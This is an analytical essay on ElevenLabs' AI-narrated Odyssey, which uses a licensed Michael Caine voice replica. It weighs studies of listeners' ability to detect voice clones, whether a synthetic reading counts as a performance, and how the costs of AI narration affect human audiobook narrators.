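Audiobook retailers often have stricter rules. Audible credits its synthetic narration to "Virtual Voice". Spotify accepts books made with ElevenLabs' tools and tells listeners in the description that a digital voice reads them. ElevenLabs released the *Odyssey* only on ElevenReader, so no outside retailer checked the narration credit.

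## Whether a replica can perform Homer

Listeners can learn from an honest credit that the voice is artificial, but not whether the thirteen-hour recording is worth hearing. People who argue about its worth tend to confuse three claims: that the replica sounds like Caine, that it reads the poem well, and that the result counts as a performance. Any of these could be true without the others. An impressionist might sound exactly like Caine and read Homer badly, and a listener could admire every sentence of this recording while agreeing with Walker Larson that there is no narrator behind it.

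The claims also need different kinds of evidence. Listening tests can show whether people mistake a cloned voice for the real one. People can judge the reading only by hearing it at length, preferably alongside a human reading of the same text. Experiments can't determine what counts as a performance, but a few lines of Bryant's translation are enough to show what a performer has to do.

### Does it sound like Caine?

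The most relevant test used ElevenLabs' own software. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used the company's quick method to clone the voices of 220 Americans from two short recordings each. They played 304 listeners pairs of clips with different words in each and, without mentioning AI, asked whether the same person was speaking in both.

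When both clips were real recordings of one person, the median listener answered "same" every time. The median was 83% when one clip was a clone and 11% when the clips came from two real people with similar voices. A clone therefore sounds much closer to the original speaker than a similar-sounding stranger does, but listeners recognise it less reliably than a real recording. The share of listeners who recognised the speaker on every trial was 59% with real recordings and 27% with clones.

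Barrington and colleagues played single clips to another 300 people and asked whether each voice was real or AI-generated. The listeners correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that people did even worse. They used 40 real voices and ElevenLabs clones of the same 40 speakers, each made from about four minutes of speech. Fifty British listeners heard one sentence per voice and called 58% of the clones human, against 62% of the real voices. Lavan and colleagues summarised each listener's ability with a standard measure:

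d′ = z(H) − z(F)

A listener's d′ is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of real voices that the listener calls human, F is the share of clones that the listener calls human, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means that the listener can't tell clones from real voices. The average d′ was 0.10 for clones, too small to distinguish from zero, and 1.30 for voices that ElevenLabs' software had invented without copying anyone.

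The overall percentages in Barrington's test correspond to a d′ of about 0.7. Lavan's figure may be lower because of how the researchers prepared the clips. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks and background noise from all of them. Barrington and colleagues left these sounds in, and the six clips that every listener judged correctly were all real recordings with audible noise, mouth clicks and hesitations. Audiobook editors remove most of these, so Lavan's figure is probably the better guide to narration. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, Barrington's team also found that people were less accurate with speech read from a script, as audiobooks are, than with spontaneous speech.

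The clips in both tests were very short, averaging 2.75 seconds in Lavan's and 5.4 in Barrington's. The *Odyssey* audiobook is nearly 9,000 times as long as Barrington's average clip. Barrington's listeners judged longer clips more accurately, but every clip was shorter than a minute. Over several hours, a listener might notice habits that aren't noticeable in a single sentence, or might get used to the voice.

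The 2026 research updates these results less than its dates suggest. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) reused Lavan's clips from 2024. Its 172 young adult participants classified only 54% of voices correctly, and their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not make the listeners better at identifying them. Perhaps people register differences that they can't use to identify AI voices, but whether those differences would spoil a long book for anyone is a guess.

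None of these experiments used a famous speaker. People who have watched Caine for decades remember his voice, which could make them quicker to notice a wrong vowel or more willing to overlook one, as audiences do with impressionists. The researchers at York and Southampton have his replica and could test which happens.

Caine's replica may sound more human if any of the 20 supporting voices in the *Odyssey* are weak. When Lavan and colleagues mixed invented voices in with the clones and the real recordings, listeners called 70% of the clones human, up from 58%, apparently because the clones sounded better next to obviously artificial voices.

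Alter recognised Caine's "distinctive, gravelly staccato" in the opening lines. Although she knew whose voice it was supposed to be, her impression agrees with the experiments. The replica very probably sounds like Caine for a few sentences at a time, but there is no good evidence on whether it does for the whole thirteen hours.

### Does it read the poem well?

How human a voice sounds is a poor guide to how good it is to listen to. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026), 455 Americans compared voices speaking the same line. Half judged which voice sounded more like a real person, and the other half judged which they would rather talk to. The two groups' answers diverged. If that happens with a line from a call centre, it could easily happen with an epic poem.

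Critics would normally fill this gap, but more than five months after the release, no one seems to have published a review that describes hearing the recording at length. Alter describes how the opening sounds, but most other writers discuss the idea of the recording. On the Christian review site Plugged In, for example, *The Odyssey … With an AI Twist* (2026) recommends the audiobook to people who want a "more classic cadence" than Christopher Nolan's film offers. It then gives Homer's first line as "Sing to me of the man, Muse, the man of twists and turns", which comes from the Robert Fagles translation that Ian McKellen reads. The AI recording opens with Bryant's words, so the article gives little evidence of how even the recording's first sentence sounds.

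Comprehension is unlikely to be the replica's weak point. Hearing researchers routinely use synthetic narrators. In *Enhanced neural speech tracking through noise indicates stochastic resonance in humans*, volunteers listened to 24 stories of about two minutes each in one of Google's voices and were asked comprehension questions about each one. Bryant's Victorian syntax is harder to follow than those stories, but it would be with a human narrator too.

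It is much less certain whether a synthetic narrator can absorb or move people, and even human narrators do not always do so. Ahrens-Schwabe, Kosch and colleagues (2026), in *First- or Third-Person*, gave 208 German speakers a novella by Arthur Schnitzler about a man whose secret lover is dying. Some read it in print, and others heard a professional narrator read it for about 41 minutes. The listeners felt less distress and less emotional involvement than the readers, but sympathised and identified with the man about as much. The researchers excluded 11 people who fell asleep during the audiobook, roughly one listener in ten.

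A listener's boredom or indifference is therefore weak evidence against AI narration, unless a human reading of the same passage does better. Ahrens-Schwabe and colleagues also mention an experiment with human and synthetic audiobook voices in which listeners reported rather little parasocial interaction, the feeling of dealing with a real person when contact is one-way. They suggest that a familiar voice might produce different results, and Caine's is very familiar.

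Listeners' beliefs about a voice can also change what they hear. *Is there a "mind" behind the music?* reports that people who attribute a piece of music to AI may be less inclined to find a story in it. In *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors*, listeners to spoken mindfulness exercises were more likely to take AI voices for human when the voices weren't labelled. The researchers thought a calm synthetic voice might particularly suit these exercises. A calm voice also suits some passages of the Odyssey, but not the killing of the suitors.

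A proper test of the *Odyssey* audiobook would separate listeners' reactions to the voice from their reactions to the AI label. Researchers could record an actor reading ten minutes of Bryant's translation, take the same passage from ElevenLabs' version, and play each recording to two groups, telling one group that the reader is a person and the other that it is software. If people disliked whichever recording was labeled AI, the problem would be their attitude to AI, but if they disliked the replica under both labels, the problem would be the reading. *Computational Narrative Understanding for Expressive Text-to-Speech* (2025) had listeners judge expressiveness and naturalness in separate tasks, with instructions to ignore the other quality each time. A test of the *Odyssey* should do the same, because a reading can sound natural without conveying the meaning of a line.

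### Thirty-eight words of Bryant

Bryant's opening asks the Muse to tell "of that sagacious man" who, "having overthrown the sacred town of Ilium", visited many nations, "learned the customs of their dwellers" and "endured great suffering on the deep". Thirty-eight words go by before the first natural stop, about fifteen seconds of audio. Anyone who reads them aloud has to make at least six decisions:

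- **The Muse.** "Tell me" can be a prayer, an order or a formula that nobody takes literally any more.
- **"Sagacious".** Odysseus's cleverness includes a great deal of lying, so the praise can be sincere or a little dry.
- **Troy.** A reader who leans on "overthrown" makes the line a boast. Leaning on "sacred" suggests that Odysseus did something terrible.
- **"Ilium".** Most people would give this name for Troy three syllables, but Bryant's ten-syllable line has room for only two, something like "ILL-yum".
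- **Line endings.** "Visited", "learned" and "endured" each end a line, with their objects at the start of the next. A slight pause after "endured" makes the listener wait to hear what he endured. Without it, the verse sounds like prose.
- **The sea.** The voice can sink on "the deep", as if the thought were finished, or stay up because much more is coming.

Human readers settle most of these decisions by having some idea of who is telling the story, rather than by working through a list, so the decisions tend to agree with one another. A narrator who finds Odysseus slightly disreputable will probably say "sagacious" drily and give "sacred" some weight.

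The producers of ElevenLabs' recording chose Bryant's translation, which fixed the words and line endings. They also set the mood, at least in part, by adding what Alter calls a "soft, melancholy" orchestral score. With that music, a listener will hear sorrow in the lines even if the voice is neutral. The model generated the stresses, pauses and pitch, and the producers accepted a take.

How much the producers shaped the reading depends on how they worked. If each of the six decisions has only two possible answers, there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to read the passage, and a producer who generates five takes hears at most five of them. Picking the best take involves real judgement, but only among the readings the model generated. A producer could get much more control by generating the passage in short phrases and choosing a take for each, though the phrases would then have to join smoothly, which is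 difficult for these models.

Producers can also use written emotion tags to tell ElevenLabs' software how a line should sound. The Creative Penn (2025) discussed these tags in an interview with Simon Patrick, who has produced several of the company's most popular AI voices. A tag might produce a sadder reading, but it is a clumsy way to get a slight hesitation after one verb. For that, someone would do better to act the line and have the software copy the performance.

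The producers had time to do some of this. If each finished hour took roughly two working weeks, or slightly less, the opening fifteen seconds received a little under twenty minutes of human work, including a share of the casting, music and checking. That is enough time for a careful person to think about the word "sacred", though it isn't evidence that anyone did.

Alter's word "staccato" raises a more specific worry, that Caine's usual delivery may not suit Bryant's verse. His clipped speech is part of what makes him recognisable, but Bryant's sentence needs a voice that carries the sense across many lines. The closer the replica stays to Caine's usual manner, the worse it may read this verse. The real Caine might have had the same trouble, or he might have changed his delivery after seeing the page.

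### McKellen and Danes

The recordings by Ian McKellen and Claire Danes would be the obvious standard for the replica if all three used the same translation. McKellen reads Fagles's, which opens with "the man" and then repeats it as "the man of twists and turns", so he can start plainly and build. Danes reads Emily Wilson's, whose first sentence is "Tell me about a complicated man", so she can pause after six words and let the listener think about "complicated". The replica reads Bryant's, which has no such place to pause until the 38th word. A listener who finds the replica stiff beside Danes may be reacting to Bryant's long opening sentence.

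All three recordings last between 13 and 14 hours, but the running times don't help show whether a replica can perform Homer, because the translations differ in length and ElevenLabs' version has music.

ElevenLabs divides the poem among 21 voices, while a solo narrator has to suggest Calypso, the Cyclops and Penelope with one. Solo narration is harder, and it gives the listener a single view of the whole story because one person decides how every character speaks. Simon Armitage's BBC radio dramatisation, with Benedict Cumberbatch as Odysseus's son Telemachus, is a closer comparison because it also has a full cast. But it is abridged to 3 hours 49 minutes, and Armitage wrote new dialogue for the actors.

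Tangcay quotes two listeners who say that McKellen "brings the characters to life" and suits Fagles's "grandiose poetry". Two opinions are weak evidence, but they do address how McKellen performs the text. Similar comments about the replica are hard to find, so the human recordings are the safer recommendation for now.

A fairer comparison would need only four short recordings, with an actor and the replica each reading a page of Bryant and a page of Wilson. Any actor can record Bryant without permission, and ElevenLabs could have the replica read Wilson with her agreement. Comparing the recordings would show how much of the difference comes from the voice and how much from the translation.

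### Does a performer have to understand the poem?

Even if the replica did well in all these tests, Larson and the narrator Adam Verner would still say that it had not performed anything, because it felt nothing and meant nothing. Feeling something and meaning something are separate requirements, and feeling is the easier one to drop.

People were already arguing in ancient Greece about whether performers of Homer needed to understand him. In Plato's dialogue *Ion*, Socrates questions a professional reciter of the epics. Ion says that his eyes fill with tears at the sad passages, but he also admits to watching the audience to see whether they are crying, because his pay depends on it. Socrates concludes that Ion has no real knowledge of what he recites. He says the Muse inspires the poet, the poet inspires the reciter and the reciter moves the crowd, like iron rings hanging in a chain from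 a magnet. If Socrates was right, reciters could move audiences to tears without understanding Homer.

In the eighteenth century Denis Diderot argued in *The Paradox of the Actor* that the best actors feel nothing while they perform. He thought an actor who depends on real tears is wonderful one night and flat the next, while one who has studied how grief looks and sounds can reproduce it whenever the part requires. Plenty of actors disagree with him, but few people would withdraw their praise for a performance on learning that the actor had felt nothing.

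Diderot's cold actor does have judgement, though, because he has studied the part and knows why he pauses where he does. Judgement is much closer to what Wilson finds missing in AI, and harder to do without. If a model stresses "sacred" only because similar sentences in its training data had a stress there, the stress doesn't reflect anyone's view of what Odysseus did to Troy.

Someone other than the voice's owner can supply the judgement. *When voices can be cloned* discusses people who speak through communication devices, and who assess an AI-generated voice partly by whether they recognise themselves in it and feel in control of it. If one of them used such a device to prepare Bryant's opening, choosing every pause and emphasis, they would clearly have performed it, even though all the sound was synthetic.

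By the same reasoning, the four producers could be the performers of this *Odyssey*, with Caine's replica as something like a puppet. ElevenLabs hints at this when it credits human taste as well as its AI tools. But a puppeteer causes every movement, whereas a producer who picks one of five takes has caused very little of what is in that take. Film editors also build performances out of takes, but an actor meant something in each of them. The comparison is stronger the more the producers directed individual lines, and it fails for the automatic edition, which nobody directed.

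Oral tradition is a weaker argument for the replica than it might seem. McMaster University's *What Christopher Nolan’s The Odyssey reveals about the adaptable nature of myth* points out that when the poems were purely oral, every performance would have been slightly different. A speech model also reads a text slightly differently each time, but its variations come from random draws, while a singer could lengthen a scene because the audience was enjoying it.

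If the producers used their judgement throughout, that can answer Wilson's objection but not fully answer Larson's, because he wants someone to mean the words as they are spoken, and nobody was speaking in this recording. His objection would also apply to the person with the communication device, who prepares the words in advance and lets a machine say them. If he accepts that case, as most people would, he accepts that a person can mean words through a synthetic voice, and the remaining dispute is about how much the producers decided.

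ElevenLabs could settle much of this question by publishing its working notes and rejected takes for a single scene, such as Penelope's conversation with the disguised Odysseus. Rejections for mispronounced names would suggest quality control. But a producer who turned down a clean take because Penelope sounded too trusting, and made a matching choice four books later when she tests Odysseus, would have been performing her.

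## Whether licensed replicas take work from narrators

ElevenLabs did not hire a narrator to read this *Odyssey*, but that took work from a narrator only if somebody would otherwise have hired one. A replica takes a job if it reads a novel that the publisher had planned to give to a human, but not if it reads a local history that would otherwise have had no audio edition. ElevenLabs says it mostly serves books of the second kind.

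The *Odyssey* audiobook did not fill a gap, because several human recordings were already on sale. It probably did not take work from a narrator either, since ElevenLabs would have had little reason to make the recording with a human. The other 20 parts may also never have been open to actors, because hiring them would have weakened a demonstration of AI voices.

Another recording of a book that is already available in audio can still do some harm, because someone who would have bought Ian McKellen's or Claire Danes's recording may choose the free one instead. An actor who was paid a fixed fee loses nothing from that missed sale. The publisher of the next translation has slightly less reason to record it, but the effect of one free recording is probably small.

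### Where the savings arise

The four producers took just over six weeks, as Alter reported. If each worked 40 hours a week on nothing else, the total is:

4 people × 6 weeks × 40 hours = 960 hours

Assuming full-time work, each finished hour of the 13.3-hour recording took about 72 hours of work. The true figure may be a good deal lower.

A human narrator working alone needs far less time. *Narrate an audiobook*, from ACX, Audible's marketplace for hiring narrators, tells newcomers to allow 6.2 hours of work for each finished hour: two for recording, three for editing and 1.2 for checking. Backstage's *How Long Does It Take to Record an Audiobook?* also gives two studio hours per finished hour. At ACX's rate, a solo reading as long as ElevenLabs' *Odyssey* would take about 83 hours. The AI version took less work than that only if each of the four producers spent under three and a half hours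 a week on it.

The comparison is a little unfair to ElevenLabs, because a solo reading has no cast, music or sound effects. A human production with 21 voices would need people to cast, direct and mix it, as well as the actors. But a replica removes only the time at the microphone, about a third of ACX's 6.2 hours. Somebody still has to listen to the result, correct it and choose between takes, and a good narrator makes that last task largely unnecessary.

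American audiobook narrators have no single union pay scale. An older Global Voice Academy page says that SAG-AFTRA members' minimum rates varied by publisher, with most paying at least $235 per finished hour. According to ACX's *SAG-AFTRA Health & Retirement Contributions*, the current minimum on ACX is $250 for a narrator who wants the job to count towards the union's health and retirement funds. The contribution comes out of the fee, leaving the narrator about $219 before tax and a handling charge. A narrator who also edits and checks the recording therefore earns about $35 per hour of work.

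At $250 per finished hour, hiring one narrator for an *Odyssey* of this length would cost about $3,300. Publishers Weekly reported that ElevenLabs' automatic conversion is free for authors. The poem is somewhat longer than an average audiobook, so using the company's self-directed tools would probably cost about $200 ($15 per finished hour), the top of their usual range.

| Way of making a 13.3-hour *Odyssey* | Work per finished hour | Cost |
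|---|---|---|
| One human narrator, at the ACX union minimum | About 6.2 hours for a newcomer | About $3,300 |
| Automatic conversion by ElevenLabs | Almost none | Free to the author |
| ElevenLabs' self-directed tools | Depends on the author | About $200, plus the author's time |
| The directed *Odyssey* | Up to about 72 hours | Not public |

If the producers cost $40 an hour, roughly the rate at which $250 covers 6.2 hours of work, the directed *Odyssey* would have used up to $38,400 of labour. That is more than eleven times the price of the solo reading, before any payment to Caine. AI narration saves a lot of money when nobody directs it, but little or none when people direct it this closely. To cut costs with a replica of a famous voice, a publisher would have to direct it much less closely than ElevenLabs directed Caine's.

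### How much AI narration people buy

Few people have bought AI-narrated audiobooks so far. *Audio Publishers Association Reports Audiobook Sales Jump 9% to $2.43 Billion* (Price, 2026) reproduces the findings of the latest surveys from the Audio Publishers Association, an American trade group, which published them in June 2026. In February, Edison Research surveyed 1,706 adults who listen to spoken-word audio. Of these, 1,020 had ever listened to an audiobook, and only 16% of that group had heard one with an AI voice. If the sample was random, that figure would be accurate to within about two percentage points.

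Willingness to try AI narration fell from 77% in 2023 to 70% in 2025 (Publishers Weekly, 2025), and then to 61% in 2026. The latest drop is too large to be sampling error alone if the surveys asked comparable people the same question. The number of AI-narrated books rose over the same period, so people may have become warier because they had heard some or read about them.

The association also found that AI narration accounted for 0.03% of audiobook sales revenue in 2025. Total revenue was $2.43 billion, so AI's share was about $730,000. At the ACX minimum rate, that would pay for roughly 220 solo readings as long as the *Odyssey*.

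Dan Holloway, news editor of the Alliance of Independent Authors, doubts the 0.03% revenue figure. He writes in *News Summary* that the number of active titles rose by 43% in a year, to 750,000, and suspects that AI tools account for much of the increase. He may be right about the titles, but the revenue figure could still be correct. If all of the roughly 225,000 added titles had AI voices, $730,000 would come to about $3 each. Books that nobody had thought worth recording before might well sell that badly.

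The revenue figure comes from association members who supply data, including Audible and the largest publishers, so it may miss AI books that authors sell through other services. It also leaves out anything free, so ElevenLabs' *Odyssey* would have added nothing to it however many people listened.

Figures from the platforms are incomplete. Audible had 50,000 to 60,000 or more titles in its synthetic Virtual Voice by mid-2025, according to VoxBooster (2026), a software vendor's blog that credits TechCrunch and Bloomberg. Audible has since announced more than 50 million minutes of listening to AI audio, which Friedman, a publishing commentator, calls a tiny percentage of the market. That is about 830,000 hours, or 14 hours per title across 60,000 titles, which is little more than one complete play of each book. The two figures may cover different periods, but they are consistent with the association's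 account of a great many titles with hardly any listeners.

Besides distributing such books, Spotify helps authors make them. Weber's *From cloning romance authors to YouTube piracy, AI is transforming audiobooks* describes a tool, built by ElevenLabs, that lets self-published authors make AI audiobooks on Spotify and publish them anywhere. A reliable count of the AI titles on Spotify is hard to find. Storytel, a Swedish subscription service, offers a "voice switcher" that lets customers choose among several AI voices, its chief executive, Helena Gustafsson, told the panel that Publishers Weekly covered. Listeners can therefore pass over a narrator even when no publisher has decided to replace one.

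Some people may have heard AI narration without knowing it. In the association's survey, 45% of audiobook listeners had used YouTube for an audiobook, up from 35%. Scroll.in's reprint of Weber's article cites a New York Times investigation that found massive AI-enabled audiobook piracy on YouTube. A pirated version of John Grisham's *The Widow* had over 80,000 views, about twice the listens shown for the Caine *Odyssey*. Such piracy takes sales from human recordings, and better licences for replicas would not stop it.

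### Which books would lose a human reader

Most books have no audio edition, but estimates of the share that do vary. A sponsored feature about Audible in Publishers Weekly (2025) put it at one in 150, or one million of roughly 150 million books in print. *Explaining AI narration* (Rijo, 2026) puts it at about one in 40. An executive at a speech-software company told AFP in 2023, in a story carried by VOA, that it was about one in 20. The sources presumably count different things. The shortage is worse in some languages than in English. Audible (2025) says that there are only about 50,000 audiobooks in Spanish for 486 million native speakers.

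The large publishers have less left to record than these ratios suggest. A publisher named Allessi, speaking on the same panel as Gustafsson, said that each of the five biggest houses had gone through its backlist, and that most of the titles had already been recorded or licensed to audio-only companies. If so, a big house that used replicas widely would mostly use them on books that could have had a human narrator. ElevenLabs' defence is much more convincing for self-published authors and small presses.

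A publisher has to guess in advance whether sales will cover the fixed cost of a human reading. If a human reading of a book as long as the *Odyssey* costs $3,300, an AI reading costs $200, and there are no other costs, a book likely to bring in $1,500 would lose money with a human narrator but make money with AI. The AI reading then adds an audiobook that the publisher would not otherwise have made.

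For a book that could pay for either, the publisher has to consider how many customers a synthetic voice would put off. The association's survey allows a crude guess. Suppose the 39% who are not willing to try AI narration would refuse to buy the AI edition, and everyone else would buy it as readily as a human one. If R is the revenue from a human reading, the publisher does better with the human when

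R − 3,300 > 0.61R − 200

which is true when R is more than about $7,900. On these assumptions, AI adds titles below $3,300, humans keep the work above $7,900, and narrators lose jobs in between.

The thresholds are only rough, because people who say they would try an AI book may not buy one, and many narrators charge more than the minimum. But many books could fall between them. Revenue in 2025 averaged about $3,240 per active title, and since bestsellers pull up the average, most titles must have earned less. Books can sell for years, so many of these titles would still eventually earn back a narrator's fee, but with little profit. Recording them is ordinary work for narrators who are not famous, and a publisher could cut those jobs without changing how it produces its bestsellers.

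Average revenue per title fell by about 24% in 2025 because the number of titles grew much faster than sales. Most of the fall probably comes from adding many books that sell almost nothing. AI books cannot have taken many sales from other books if they earned only 0.03% of revenue.

Publishers' public statements are compatible with narrators either losing work or keeping it. In 2023 an Audible spokesperson said that professional narration would remain "core" and that human and synthetic readings could "coexist" (Dawn, 2023), but both could coexist even if half as many narrators had work. Since then Audible has been testing AI narration and translation, and has offered ACX narrators replicas of their own voices. *Who is Narrating the Future?* (Cox, 2026) covered a white paper for the Frankfurt Book Fair, which found that the audio industry was adopting AI more widely but still had reservations.

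### What narrators report

The largest recent survey of voice actors is *The State of Voiceover* (2026), by the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), an American advocacy group. It collected 1,379 responses in January and February 2026. According to NAVA, 21% of those who answered said they had knowingly lost work to AI-generated voices. Reports differ on whether the figure in the previous year's survey was 14% or 15%.

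Respondents were not a random sample, since they came from social media posts, Facebook groups for voice actors and NAVA's mailing list. Someone who has lost work to AI also has more reason than others to respond. The same was presumably true a year earlier, so the increase is better evidence than the level. The survey also covers all voice work, including video games and corporate training, where clients may care less about performance than audiobook publishers do.

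NAVA asked people how they knew they had lost work to synthetic voices. Some clients had told them that a synthetic voice was faster and cheaper. Others had simply stopped sending work, with little or no notice, which could have happened for other reasons. A few people had heard a synthetic version of their own voice in use. The word "knowingly" matters because an actor who never gets an audition can't tell whether the part went to software.

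British evidence is similar but less alarming. The *State of the Industry Report 2025* (2025) surveyed subscribers to a British voiceover site and found that 58% called the industry unhealthy, 30% were neutral and 12% called it healthy. Respondents were less worried than a year before. About 30% earned more than 95% of their income from voice work, down from about 40% two years earlier, but the survey does not show how much of that fall is due to AI.

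For audiobooks, there are only conflicting individual accounts. In 2023 the narrator Tanya Eby told AFP that her workload had halved in six months. Adam Verner still turns down books because he is busy. Julia Whelan, one of the best-known American narrators, says the finances of the job make "zero sense" in an interview that Value the Markets reposted as *Julia Whelan has narrated 600 audiobooks and counting*. She is complaining about how narrators are paid in a growing industry. Asked about celebrities who read audiobooks, she thought there was still enough work for everyone.

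Some voice actors earn money from replicas instead. *A voiceover artist earns nearly $5K a month renting her voice* (Royle, 2026) profiles one who recorded for a single day. Her income equals what a narrator would earn at the ACX minimum for about 20 finished hours a month, or one and a half *Odysseys*. Her case is unusual. Nearly a third of voice actors in NAVA's survey had been asked to license their voices for AI, often for a one-time fee, according to BriefGlance's *Voices of Concern* (2026). An actor who accepts a one-time fee earns nothing more, however much the replica is used. Still, 60% of respondents told NAVA (2025) that they would be open to having a replica made ethically.

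### Testing Ballerini's prediction

Edoardo Ballerini's prediction is about famous replicas, but none of these figures separates them from ordinary synthetic voices. Famous replicas would crowd out other narrators only if licences were cheap, approval was quick, and listeners wanted the result.

If a publisher used a famous replica for a 13.3-hour book and paid someone $40 an hour to check and correct it, at two hours of work per finished hour, the checking would cost about $1,060. The software would cost another $200. Using the replica would then be cheaper than hiring a narrator for $3,300 only if the licence cost less than about $2,000. A publisher might pay more for the licence if the name sold extra copies, or if the alternative was a star narrator with a much higher rate.

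Michael Caine's actual fee is private. A fee of $2,000 per book sounds far too low for him, but licensing his voice for 500 books at once would earn him a million dollars without narrating any of them. A licence could also take a share of sales and charge nothing up front, which would suit a publisher unsure whether a book would sell. Human narrators can compete on those terms to some extent. ACX has deals that combine at least $100 per finished hour with a share of royalties, so a solo *Odyssey* could cost as little as $1,330 up front.

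Whelan observed that celebrities tend to narrate books with the budget to hire them. Narrating also takes days in a studio, which keeps most celebrities away from most books. A replica removes the need for studio time, but budgets will still be a limit until licences become cheap.

Approval for high-profile voices currently often takes several weeks or longer. That may be acceptable for a book with a normal schedule of two or three months, but it rules out the rush jobs that Verner passes on to colleagues. A star who had to consider hundreds of requests separately would also soon need staff to do it. An estate or actor could avoid the delay by approving a publisher's whole list in advance. Caine's replica is already available for automatic narration without separate requests, so famous replicas could spread through listeners' choices in an app even if few publishers license one.

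Evidence about demand is contradictory. People say they are less willing to try AI narration than they were, but *Can AI audiobooks narrate better than humans?* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports a study in which listeners rated AI-narrated audiobooks as more engaging and of higher quality than human-narrated ones. Perhaps people dislike the idea of AI narration more than the sound of it. In Gustafsson's experience at Storytel, clones of popular narrators get many listens, which suggests that a familiar voice may overcome some of the reluctance.

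If it does, narrators could lose better-selling books too. In the earlier calculation, they kept every book worth more than about $7,900 because a synthetic voice lost 39% of the buyers. Suppose a famous replica lost only 10% and its licence cost $1,000, bringing the total with software and checking to $2,260. The publisher would then earn more by using the replica on books worth up to about $10,400. This depends heavily on the licence fee. At $2,000, the publisher would save only about $40, which is less than it would lose on nearly any book if a tenth of the buyers left.

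There are few examples so far. The closest to what Ballerini fears is a plan by Bolinda, an Australian audiobook company. Weber reports that it intends to make a "bespoke" replica of the romance novelist Barbara Cartland's voice, with her estate's agreement. Cartland died in 2000 and left more than 700 novels, so one licence could supply a narrator for many projects. Even then, narrators would lose work only on the novels that Bolinda would otherwise have paid someone to read. A clearer case would be a publisher that used a human narrator for the early volumes of a series and a replica of a famous voice for the next one.
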